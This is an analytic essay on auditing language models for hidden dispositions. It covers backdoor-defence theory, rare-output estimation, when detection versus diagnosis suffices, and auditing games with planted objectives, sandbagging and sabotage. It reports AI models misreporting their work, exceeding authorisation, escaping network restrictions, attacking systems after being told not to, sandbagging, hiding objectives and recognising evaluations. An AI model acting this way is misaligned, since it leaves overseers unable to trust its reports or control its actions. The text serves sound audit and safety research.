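An auditor who cannot find a rare trigger in advance may still be able to recognise it when someone uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses this task as a game. An attacker chooses a function $f$ and a distribution of inputs, and a trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker replaces $f$ with a function $f^*$ that gives a different answer at the trigger but differs from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. A defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must decide which.

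The random trigger matters because an attacker who saw it before choosing both functions could make the clean and backdoored cases look exactly alike. The defender could then only guess.

The defender can use learning to check a suspicious input. The defender draws random inputs, labels them with the function received, and trains a learner on these examples. The learner then predicts the answer for the suspicious input. If the function is $f^*$ and $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the examples probably include no input where $f^*$ differs from $f$. The learner will therefore tend to predict $f$'s answer, which differs from $f^*$'s at the trigger. The defender repeats this with fresh examples and takes a majority vote.

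With unlimited computing time, how well any defence can work depends on the VC dimension of the class of functions. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defence can be almost always right exactly when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that changes one input in a million, their proof gives an error of about 1.5%.

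If an efficient algorithm can learn the class, the defence is efficient too. The converse fails in an idealised setting where all programs can use the same random function. In that setting, Christiano and colleagues construct a class that is easy to defend but hard to learn. They have not found a natural class with this property.

Decision trees show how a defender can avoid learning altogether. A decision tree checks one bit of the input after another until it reaches an endpoint, called a leaf, which gives the answer. A leaf $d$ steps deep receives a fraction $2^{-d}$ of random inputs. If the trigger reaches a leaf $a$ steps deep in $f$ and one $b$ steps deep in $f^*$, the two trees disagree on every input that follows both paths, so

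$$2^{-(a+b)}\le\varepsilon .$$

For $\varepsilon=2^{-60}$, at least one leaf must be 30 or more steps deep. In a clean tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one random input in a million goes that deep. The defender can therefore reject any input that does, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

Learning these trees takes much more work. Christiano and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm that learns them from uniformly random examples alone, but methods based on the Goldreich–Levin theorem succeed when the learner can choose which inputs to query. A defender who has the tree can answer those queries by running it.

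Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some insertions are undetectable by any efficient method, even one with full access to the program.

Christiano and colleagues also describe concurrent work by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, in which the defender corrects the answer instead of flagging the input. They construct efficient defences for functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial. An exactly linear function shows why correction can be possible. For any random $r$,

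$$f(x)=f(x+r)-f(r),$$

so the defender can compute the answer at a suspicious input from the answers at two random ones, where a rare backdoor is unlikely to be active.

Applying these results to language models is an inference, and the theorems guarantee little at that scale. A large network's VC dimension is typically at least comparable to its number of weights. For a network with ten billion weights, the learning defence would be guaranteed to work only against triggers much rarer than one input in ten billion. It may also work against more common triggers, since networks often learn from far fewer examples than worst-case theory requires, but only experiments could show this.

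The learning defence works better when the trigger is rarer, but finding the trigger by sampling prompts gets harder. An imitation trained on a model's ordinary answers is unlikely to learn a behaviour that appears once in a billion prompts, so the two models would disagree when the trigger appeared. However, the auditor would get a triggering prompt only after someone had used it. The imitation would probably learn a behaviour that appears on 1% of prompts, so comparing the models would miss it, but sampling a few hundred prompts should produce examples.

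## What each audit decision requires

If an auditor detects a disposition but cannot find its trigger, the developer may still know enough to withhold the model from release. Removing the disposition by retraining usually requires knowing more.

### A criterion for choosing the task

Detecting a hidden disposition is enough unless the best action depends on which disposition it is, in which case the auditor needs to recover it. This criterion is an inference from elementary decision theory, and it assumes the detector can be trusted.

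Write $L(a,d)$ for the loss from taking action $a$ when the disposition is $d$, and $P(d)$ for the auditor's belief about $d$ after a positive test. An auditor who knows only that some disposition is present picks the action with the smallest average loss. An auditor who also knows $d$ picks the best action for that $d$. The value of recovery is the difference between the two:

$$V=\min_a\sum_d P(d)\,L(a,d)\;-\;\sum_d P(d)\,\min_a L(a,d).$$

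It is zero exactly when a single action is best for every disposition that the auditor thinks possible.

Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that a flagged model merely overstates its confidence and a 20% chance that it sabotages code. Withholding the model means a loss of 10 units in either case. Releasing it with a warning means a loss of 2 units if it is overconfident and 100 if it sabotages code. Without further information, withholding is better, because releasing would lose 21.6 units on average. A developer who could find out which disposition the model had would release it only if it was overconfident, and would lose 3.6 units on average, so finding out is worth up to 6.4 units. If releasing an overconfident model meant a loss of 20 units instead of 2, withholding would be better in both cases and finding out would not reduce the loss.

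The table applies the criterion to four decisions.

| Decision | Does the best action depend on which disposition it is? | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding a release | Usually not, if every plausible disposition is unacceptable | Detection |
| Judging severity | Yes, through how much harm it does and how often | A description of the harmful output and an estimate of its probability |
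| Repairing the model | Usually | Recovery, or independent knowledge of the correct behaviour |
| Declaring the model safe | Yes, because tests miss some dispositions more often than others | A miss rate for each plausible kind of disposition, or refutation |

### Withholding a release

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, gave the reasons to the Wall Street Journal, whose report appears in Mint as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. Internal tests had shown that the model was worse than its predecessor at telling users truthfully what it had and had not done, and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. It sometimes turned to external tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

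OpenAI knew much less about the cause. Jain said that the company would still have to investigate the root cause, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* also describes the investigation as planned. OpenAI based its decision only on the model's conduct. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to the user.

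This is more than detection, since OpenAI could describe what the model did wrong. But the decision did not depend on the cause. The model would have been too unreliable to release whether the fault came from a badly designed reward, the training data or a side effect of making the model more persistent. OpenAI also had little reason to worry about a false alarm, because it had seen the misconduct itself in tests, whereas an edge count or an unusual average gives only indirect evidence.

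The decision to stop a training run can also rest on detection alone. Mint reports that a week earlier an agent based on a different OpenAI model had got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. A monitoring system flagged the incident within 15 minutes, and OpenAI paused training on its most capable models. A monitor that had to explain the agent's behaviour before raising an alarm would have been slower and no more useful for deciding whether to pause.

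The decision to withhold one version required no diagnosis, but the decision about what to build next depends on the cause of the fault. Engadget reports that OpenAI will keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. This is reasonable if the fault arose in the training that turned the base model into GPT-6.1 Astra. If the fault was already in the base model, the later versions may inherit it.

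### Judging severity without a trigger

A harmful behaviour is more serious if it does more damage or happens more often. Developers usually measure frequency by sampling. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol by simulating more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as Sol.

Auditors can compare common faults by sampling on this scale, but they learn little about rare ones. If a behaviour never appears in 54,000 independent tasks, its true rate is probably below about 1 in 18,000. A model that handles a billion similar requests could still show it more than 50,000 times.

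Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked whether one can estimate a much smaller probability without running the model billions of times. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Python code or English words. In place of the harmful output, they chose a single token and tried to estimate how often the model would rank it first.

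For each model and type of input, the tests covered 256 tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. These probabilities came from running the model on about 4.3 billion inputs, but each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs. If a token has a probability of one in ten million, 65,536 random inputs have less than a 1% chance of including one that produces it.

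One group of methods searches for inputs that produce the token and then corrects for having searched. If $p$ is the original distribution of inputs and $q$ is a distribution that favours promising ones, then

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t]=\mathbb E_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf 1\{M(x)=t\}\right],$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's output and $t$ is the chosen token. An input that the search makes 1,000 times more common counts for only a thousandth as much. This technique, importance sampling, gives the right answer on average, but it returns zero if the search finds no input that works. It therefore requires the auditor to solve part of the recovery problem.

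The other group works from the model's internal activations. The main method, quadratic logit decomposition, records the activations just before the output for many ordinary inputs. It splits each activation into two components that are uncorrelated across the inputs, then combines the first component of every activation with the second component of every other. In principle, 65,536 activations give 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate is the share of combinations that would make the model choose the token, and the method produces it without finding an input that does so.

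In Wu and Hilton's experiments, the two search methods, both forms of importance sampling, beat the decomposition. The decomposition beat a simple bell-curve fit, which was hardly better than a constant guess. The search that treated input tokens separately did best on the smaller models, and the one that could exploit combinations of tokens did best on the larger ones.

Before computing that ranking, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which an auditor would lack. They did this because many estimates were exactly zero, which made the score infinite. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same models and inputs with a score that stays finite at zero and needs no such adjustment. The search methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The decomposition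 avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens. It assumes its two components are independent, but they are uncorrelated and need not be independent.

Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It starts with a population of activations and scores each by how close it comes to producing the token. It discards those that score below a threshold, copies the rest, and moves the copies at random without letting their scores fall below the threshold. It then raises the threshold and repeats these steps until the remaining activations produce the token. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survived each stage. If half survive each stage, 30 stages give an estimate of about one in a billion.

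Which method is best depends on the cost of each kind of error. With roughly equal penalties for estimates that are too high and too low, the staged method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the decomposition on the two-layer model. Wu and Hilton's score instead penalises an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$ by

$$\frac pq-\ln\frac pq-1.$$

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and only 1.4 for one ten times too high. The decomposition did better than the staged method on this score because its errors were mostly overestimates. Parulekar and Liu conclude that audits for catastrophic risks may reasonably prefer a method that overestimates. The same bias would be a drawback for an auditor who wanted to know which of two models was worse.

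The staged method moves activations according to a fitted formula for how they are distributed, and where the formula fit poorly, some estimates were far too low. The method may also count activations that no real input would produce.

### What a small probability leaves out

Estimating a probability can be easy even when finding an input is practically impossible. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 seemingly random bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives one particular output, but we can estimate the probability of that output as about $2^{-256}$ by treating the bits as random.

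Someone who chose an input and computed its output could then produce that output at will, even if it were rare on random inputs. An estimate of how often an output occurs therefore measures severity only if the inputs in use resemble those behind the estimate.

A short calculation makes this dependence exact. Suppose no input is more than $R$ times as likely in deployment as it was in the audit. Then for any harmful event $E$,

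$$\Pr_{\text{deployment}}[E]\;\le\;R\cdot\Pr_{\text{audit}}[E].$$

With $R=1{,}000$, a probability of one in a billion in the audit means at most one in a million in deployment. For an attacker who always sends the same harmful prompt, the right-hand side is at least 1, so the estimate provides no protection.

The auditor also has to specify the harmful output in advance. Recovery normally includes both a description of the behaviour and the inputs that trigger it. Of these, a decision about severity requires only the description. This is easy to give in the experiments, where the output is a single token, but in practice the worrying outputs are long answers or sequences of actions. Wu and Hilton suggest defining such outputs by another model's verdict, for instance by asking GPT-4 whether a piece of code contains bugs.

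Some later methods handle longer outputs. Parulekar and Liu describe one by Angell and colleagues (2026), which estimates how often a model would give a harmful answer if asked the same question many times. It alters the model's activations to make harmful answers common, then corrects for the alteration, as importance sampling does. This takes far fewer samples than asking the question repeatedly, but the auditor must already have a question to ask. Jones and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small test set to the much larger number of queries expected in deployment.

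### Repairing the model

Repairing a model usually requires more knowledge than withholding it, because a change that corrects one fault may do nothing about another. Even a correct description of the behaviour may not be enough. Engadget reports that OpenAI plans to use reinforcement learning that rewards the right conduct. Jain told the Journal that this involves a trade-off, because a model that stays strictly within its permissions may also give up too easily when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI calls this second fault laziness, and GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on it. If the same training also made the model more likely to exceed its permissions, a repair that reverses that training could bring the laziness back.

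Wu and Hilton propose a way to repair a model without finding the trigger. If an estimate of a harmful output's probability changes smoothly with the model's weights, a developer can adjust the weights to lower it. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad outputs and train the model to answer them properly. With activation-based methods, it would be a new kind of training, which might work even where nobody could find such an input.

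Training against an estimate could lower it by making the estimator's assumptions false while the true probability stayed the same. Wu and Hilton's experiments do not test whether this happens. The decomposition, for example, would underestimate the probability if its two components tended to reach extreme values together, because recombining them at random would break up those pairs. Developers who train against an estimate therefore need a different method to check the result.

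The correction method by Goldwasser and colleagues, described in the previous section, repairs a model's answers without establishing whether anything is wrong. Suppose a model should compute a linear function of its input bits modulo 2, but an attacker has made it wrong on up to 1% of inputs. If a defender computes each answer from the model's answers to two random inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time, even at the attacker's trigger. A majority vote over 15 such results is wrong less than once in a billion times.

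The defender runs the model 30 times and gets the right answer whether or not the model has a backdoor, without learning which is the case. But this requires knowing that the correct function is linear, and most questions people ask a language model don't have that structure. For example, the defender can't work out the right answer to a medical question from the model's answers to two random ones.

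The methods differ in what the developer has to know.

| Method of repair | What the developer must know about the fault | What the developer must know about correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | The harmful output and inputs that produce it | The right answers to those inputs |
| Lowering an estimate based on activations | The harmful output | How to preserve the model's other abilities |
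| Rewarding correct conduct | The kind of conduct and tasks on which it appears | How to recognise correct conduct |
| Correcting answers with random inputs | Only that it affects few inputs | A rule linking the answers to different inputs |

A developer can therefore repair a model without recovering the planted structure, but doing so requires a precise account of what the model should do. The developer may have such an account for a narrow task such as arithmetic. For a general assistant, finding the fault will often be easier than specifying correct behaviour everywhere.

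### Declaring a model safe

To declare a model safe, an auditor has to draw a conclusion from a negative result. How much a negative result should change the auditor's belief depends on the test's two error rates and on how likely a disposition was beforehand. If $\pi$ is that prior probability, $h$ is the rate at which the test flags models with a disposition and $f$ is the rate at which it flags clean ones, then Bayes' rule gives

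$$\Pr[\text{disposition}\mid\text{negative}]=\frac{\pi(1-h)}{\pi(1-h)+(1-\pi)(1-f)}.$$

Suppose that 1% of models have a harmful disposition, and that a test flags 90% of these and 5% of clean models. Among 10,000 models, 100 have the disposition, and the test flags 90 of them along with 495 clean ones. A flagged model therefore has a 15% chance of having the disposition. Of the 9,415 models that pass, ten have it, or about 0.1%.

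Even a 15% chance that a flagged model is harmful can justify withholding it. At that rate there are 5.5 false alarms for every true one, so withholding is the better choice if releasing a harmful model would do more than 5.5 times as much harm as delaying a clean one.

The 0.1% is less secure because it assumes that the 90% hit rate holds for every disposition the model might have. Suppose half of the possible dispositions are too weak or too well hidden for the test to detect, so it flags models that have them no more often than clean models. The test then misses about 52 of the 100 harmful models, and the chance that a passing model is harmful is 0.6%. The table also includes a case with a higher prior, which an auditor might hold for a model whose close relatives have misbehaved.

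| Probability before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result | After a negative result, if half of the dispositions are undetectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 82% | 2.6% | 12% |

Repeating the test does not solve this problem. More negative results would practically rule out the dispositions that the test can detect, but would not affect the auditor's belief about the others. However many times the model passes, the probability never falls below about 0.5% with a 1% prior, or 11% with a 20% prior. Only a different kind of test, or the kind of refuter described in "Proving that nothing is hidden", could lower it further.

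Two sets of tests on GPT-6 Astra show how much can depend on the choice of test. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then built an evaluation to test whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

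The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found the opposite ranking in its own simulations. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attempt to tamper with software that others rely on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. In some runs, Astra kept attacking after being explicitly told that anything not listed was out of bounds. The institute had switched off OpenAI's standard safeguards, and it said Astra's awareness of being in a simulation could have influenced some of its behaviour.

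The two results are consistent because the tasks were different. But an auditor who had seen only the first would have had a perfect score and a misleading comparison. A score of 0% on a test built around one incident is good evidence that the model no longer repeats that incident, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't exceed its authority in other ways, especially if the developers had the same incident in mind when they trained it.

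### Whether an auditor must explain the behaviour

A model that recognises tests and behaves well in all of them passes as often as a clean model, so a negative result gives the auditor no reason to change their belief. This is a practical concern with Astra. Transformer, a news site about AI, reports that Astra mentioned being under evaluation much more often than Sol in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Astra also writes down less of its reasoning, so it may recognise evaluations even more often than these mentions suggest. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator that tested Astra before release, concluded that this made its own results much less informative.

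One response is to ask for an explanation of what produces the model's good behaviour, since an auditor who knew that it depended on recognising a test could discount it. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, comes close to this position. In remarks quoted by Transformer, he said he was deeply worried that models' written reasoning was becoming less useful for monitoring. He considers such monitoring a core part of the defence against misalignment and sees no good substitute for it at present. His argument concerns written reasoning, but it applies more strongly to an account of the internal mechanism, because written reasoning can omit what actually drives a model's behaviour.

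Wu and Hilton offer an alternative that does not require the auditor to explain the model's behavior. The auditor would construct a distribution that gives a nonzero probability to every input the model might meet in deployment, then estimate the probability that an input drawn from it leads to a catastrophic output. Catastrophe would have to be defined strictly enough that a well-meaning model could not cause one by accident. A model that misbehaved only outside tests should then have a higher estimate than a clean one, even if nobody could find the input that triggers the misbehavior or understand the mechanism behind it.

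This is the best case for auditing by detection alone, and in principle it solves the problem of models that recognise tests, but it requires far more than current methods can deliver. The experiments dealt with probabilities down to one in a billion, while a distribution spread evenly over all prompts of 100 tokens would give each prompt a probability of about $10^{-470}$. A better distribution would concentrate on realistic prompts, but it would still have to cover rare triggers that the auditor had not thought of.

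An auditor has a stronger reason to require an explanation when declaring a model safe than when recommending against its release. If tests have already revealed a fault, waiting to find the mechanism before recommending against release would leave users exposed to it. Certifying a model without knowing the mechanism, however, means relying on the model to behave the same way in use as it did in tests.

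### Who gets the necessary access

So far, calls for outside audits mainly concern access and independence. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) reports that 22 company scientists, academics and independent experts have urged policymakers to place auditors inside frontier AI companies and set concrete safety requirements. The group includes Jack Clark of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. Engadget reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight.

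The decision criterion suggests that such access would matter most for repairing a model or declaring it safe, though this too is an inference. An outside auditor can often find enough misconduct to justify withholding a model just by testing it. For repair, an auditor inside the company could examine the training data and compare versions from different stages of training to find out when the fault appeared. For a declaration of safety, the auditor could ask the company to train clean versions for comparison and run the same test on them. That would replace an assumed false-alarm rate, like the 5% in the calculation above, with a measured one. The miss rate would still be harder to establish, because the company can plant only the dispositions that someone has thought of.

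## What audits of language models have detected and recovered

The 90% hit rate and 5% false-alarm rate in the previous section were only examples. Researchers measure such rates by planting a disposition in a model and asking other people, or AI agents, to find it. The published scores are hard to compare because they come from different tasks. Some auditors had to name the disposition in a model they knew had been altered. Others had to identify which models had something wrong with them, and only a few also had to recognize when a model had nothing wrong with it.

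### Naming a hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a blind game with one altered model. A group of researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model, on documents about 52 invented errors of reward models, including the preference for chocolate recipes described earlier. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors. It also exploited the other five, so it had apparently learned to seek high scores in general. Finally, the researchers trained it to hide this objective.

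Four teams investigated the model without knowing how the first group had trained it. Three of them had a representative sample of the training data. After a period of open investigation, each team received one example of the model's 52 bad habits and had to explain its cause and list the other habits with the same cause. Only the three teams with training data succeeded.

On the most successful team, one researcher found the crucial documents in 90 minutes using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity down into features that are easier to interpret than single neurons. The researcher gave the model sentences about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked at which features became active. One responded to text about reward-model errors, and the training texts that activated it most strongly led the researcher to the documents. Once a team had found the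 documents, it could read the full list of errors in them or ask the model for it.

This game scored teams on whether they could name what was wrong with a model. They had only one model and knew it had a problem, so the result does not show how often they would have noticed a problem unprompted or reported one in a clean model. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams. It also points out that real training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains the fault.

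Anthropic then studied eight auditing techniques more systematically. A search for training documents similar in meaning to the researcher's sentence worked as well as the autoencoder, so the autoencoder's success had a simpler explanation than access to hidden knowledge. But when the query was a chocolate omelette recipe, the search returned only more recipes, while the autoencoder still revealed features about reward-model errors that were active as the model wrote the recipe. Switching those features on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

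Another technique makes the model write the user's side of the conversation, where its training to conceal its objective has less effect. In the original model, 1.2% of these samples revealed something about reward-model errors, as did 11.4% of samples in which the model completed a third-person description of its own strange behaviour. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the altered model on Llama 3.3 70B, using the same documents but a simpler training method. Both rates fell to nearly zero after the rebuilt model was trained to conceal its objective.

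Sheshadri and colleagues found an internal feature that became active when their model exploited very different errors, for example by adding needless decimal places or recommending films. The feature also responded to the documents about reward models. In the unaltered Llama model, however, it responds mainly to technical text, including chemistry. Sheshadri and colleagues ran no auditing game, so they do not know whether the feature would have led an auditor to the objective.

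Human auditors are scarce, and each can play a given game only once. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), Anthropic's researchers gave the original game to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent identified the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fix on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%.

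For comparison, four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success 43% of the time. A larger pool should succeed more often unless the attempts share the same mistakes or the pooling loses correct answers. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so its score on a new game might be lower.

### Fifty-six altered models

*AuditBench* extends this approach to 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 behaviours each planted in four ways. The researchers trained half of the models on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and half on documents that describe it. They then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the models not to confess. The behaviours range from flattery, which appears in many answers, to narrow ones such as giving only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic.

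The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which can chat with the altered model and usually has one extra tool. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens, then submits up to ten guesses. An attempt succeeds if another language model judges that any guess describes the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 attempts per model with each tool.

| Tool in addition to chat | Attempts that named the behaviour |
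|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with automatic prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with automatic prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer the agent has begun, with automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without automatic prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, a program that holds probing conversations | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

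The three best tools use a second language model to write up to 100 varied prompts at once. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than chat alone.

How the researchers had trained a model mattered as much as the tool. Averaged over tools, the agent named 51.3% of behaviours in models trained on documents with the weaker concealment method, and 22.2% in models trained on conversations with the stronger method. In the latter models, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Continuing raw text worked in more than 80% of attempts on models trained on documents, probably because that format resembles their training.

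The effect of white-box tools also depends on the model being audited. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by between three and four points on models with the stronger concealment training.

Extra information can make an agent less successful if the agent uses it badly. *AuditBench* found that some tools produced good evidence when tested alone but did not help the agent, and calls this the tool-to-agent gap. The agent never used the basic tool for continuing raw text in two thirds of the attempts that offered it. Agents that read Petri's summaries sent about a third as many prompts of their own as agents with chat alone, and in half of these attempts they used the prompts to test ideas from the summaries. Altering activations to make models more honest often made them admit to faults they did not have, so agents followed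 false leads.

Agents also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One planted behaviour was writing programs that pass specific tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to competitive programming problems, but the agents then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Another model became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and agents mistook this for sycophancy even though the summaries described the enthusiasm directly. The researchers conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy, but thinking of the right one among many is hard. The planted clique problem is similar, because checking whether a proposed set of vertices is a clique is much easier than finding the planted one.

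*AuditBench* scores only whether the agent names the planted behaviour. None of its 56 targets is an unmodified model, so its results can't give a false-alarm rate. The agent's instructions state that someone has planted a behaviour and tell it to keep looking even when it is certain. The agent would probably still submit guesses if given a clean model, as a recovery algorithm returns $k$ vertices even from a graph with nothing planted.

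An agent with ten guesses can also succeed by luck. If it happened to list flattery, deference to users, self-promotion and emotional bonding for every model, it could be right about four of the 14 behaviours, or 29% of the models, without sending a prompt. The success rate with chat alone is not much higher, at 35.5%.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports a better result on *AuditBench* than any of the white-box and black-box tools it was compared with. The method trains a small add-on that makes a model describe the behaviours it learned in fine-tuning. The add-on worked on *AuditBench* although its own training used quite different behaviours and methods. But the benchmark has no clean models, so the score does not show how often the add-on would make an ordinary model confess to something false. This is worth measuring because the models with altered activations made false confessions.

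### Games that included clean models

Two blind games had clean models among the targets, and their results were almost opposite. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, in which the hidden behaviour was sandbagging, or concealing an ability during a test. One team trained two models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It also prepared three models that did not sandbag but had harmless oddities, such as double negatives or sudden changes of language. A second team had to decide which models were sandbagging and on which tests.

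The auditors first spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, because they flagged all three clean models and missed one of the two sandbaggers. They would have classified three correctly by flagging none. The auditors then had another 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two models correctly, the same number as if they had flagged all five.

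Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question still restored the full performance of every sandbagger. It sometimes raised the scores of clean models too, so an improvement was unreliable evidence of sandbagging. But a developer who only wants to measure a model's true ability can apply the training to every model without finding out which ones were sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this as a short-term measure, though they warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for other reasons.

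Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work inside Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two versions without this training. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts per run, and a researcher who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits had two hours to study the results.

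The researcher classified all five models correctly, with more than 97% confidence that the three saboteurs were trying to do harm and less than 50% confidence that either clean model was. The researcher also found explicit examples of sabotage, so the result covers noticing and naming the sabotage as well as clearing the clean models. Working alone, the automated auditor identified only one of the three saboteurs.

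It missed the other two because it averaged over thousands of transcripts. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but the overall report left those examples out, and the average scores were no higher than those of the clean models. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Adding everything up worked for the graph with ten billion vertices because the background was uniform, but here the clean models also misbehaved erratically, and a few transcripts showing sabotage hardly moved the average. Treutlein and colleagues note that scores alone would have identified every sabotaging model if the clean models had behaved as well as the released Sonnet 4.5.

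The two games differ in ways that could explain the results. Taylor and colleagues' opponents chose harmless oddities to cause false alarms, and they trained their sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model. Treutlein and colleagues did not try to hide the sabotage, and two of the saboteurs sometimes stated their intentions. The games also used very few models. An auditor who flagged half of all clean models would still pass both of Treutlein and colleagues' clean models a quarter of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5%, an auditor would have to pass about 59 clean models without a mistake, and those models would need a realistic range of harmless differences.

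Telling altered models from clean ones is easier when the auditor knows which behaviour to look for. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a different agent received a description of a behaviour and wrote a test for it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. It failed mostly on subtle or rare behaviours. The agent was detecting behaviours that had already been named, so the result is little evidence of how an auditor would find an unknown one.

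### An alarm without a diagnosis

Activation probes come closest to detection without recovery. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of a network's internal activations and flags the activations when the sum exceeds a threshold. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) applied probes built from generic pairs of exchanges to models with backdoors. In these exchanges, the user asks whether the model is doing something dangerous and the model answers yes or no. The pairs contained no information about the trigger or the behaviour.

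The probes nevertheless predicted when a model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour a higher value than a randomly chosen harmless case. The task required only detecting misbehaviour, not naming it.

The probe gives an answer for each prompt, whereas the edge count gives one answer for the whole graph. A prompt that sets off an alarm probably contains the trigger, so the alarm is a large step towards recovery. But, like the backdoor defences described earlier, the probe can raise an alarm only once the trigger has appeared.

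A probe with a high AUROC can still raise more false alarms than true ones when triggers are rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of triggered prompts and flags 1% of ordinary ones. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the probe raises more than 10,000 false alarms for each true one.

Later work gave reasons to doubt that the result would apply to other models. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (2025) suggests that simple probes may have been enough because the test models were too simple. *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports another paper's claim that such probes do not generalise to deception that nobody intended to train.

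Taylor and colleagues tested probes against opponents who were trying to defeat them. The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many tests, and did much better than reading transcripts. But harmless habits such as double negatives also triggered them. The auditors lacked a good set of normal activations to calibrate the probes on and did not know what the probes were responding to, so they had no good way to tell true alarms from false ones. When the probes and the transcripts disagreed, the auditors relied too much on the transcripts, even though the probe had detected something real.

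### Verdicts on released models

Audits of released models have no planted answer, so nobody can score them the same way. A positive finding can still be convincing, because other people can read the transcript and judge the conduct. In October 2025 Anthropic used Petri to test 14 leading models with 111 starting instructions and elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse. In July 2026 Anthropic published case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels for AI monitoring and coached whistleblowers. These audits identified harmful conduct, but nobody knows how much they missed.

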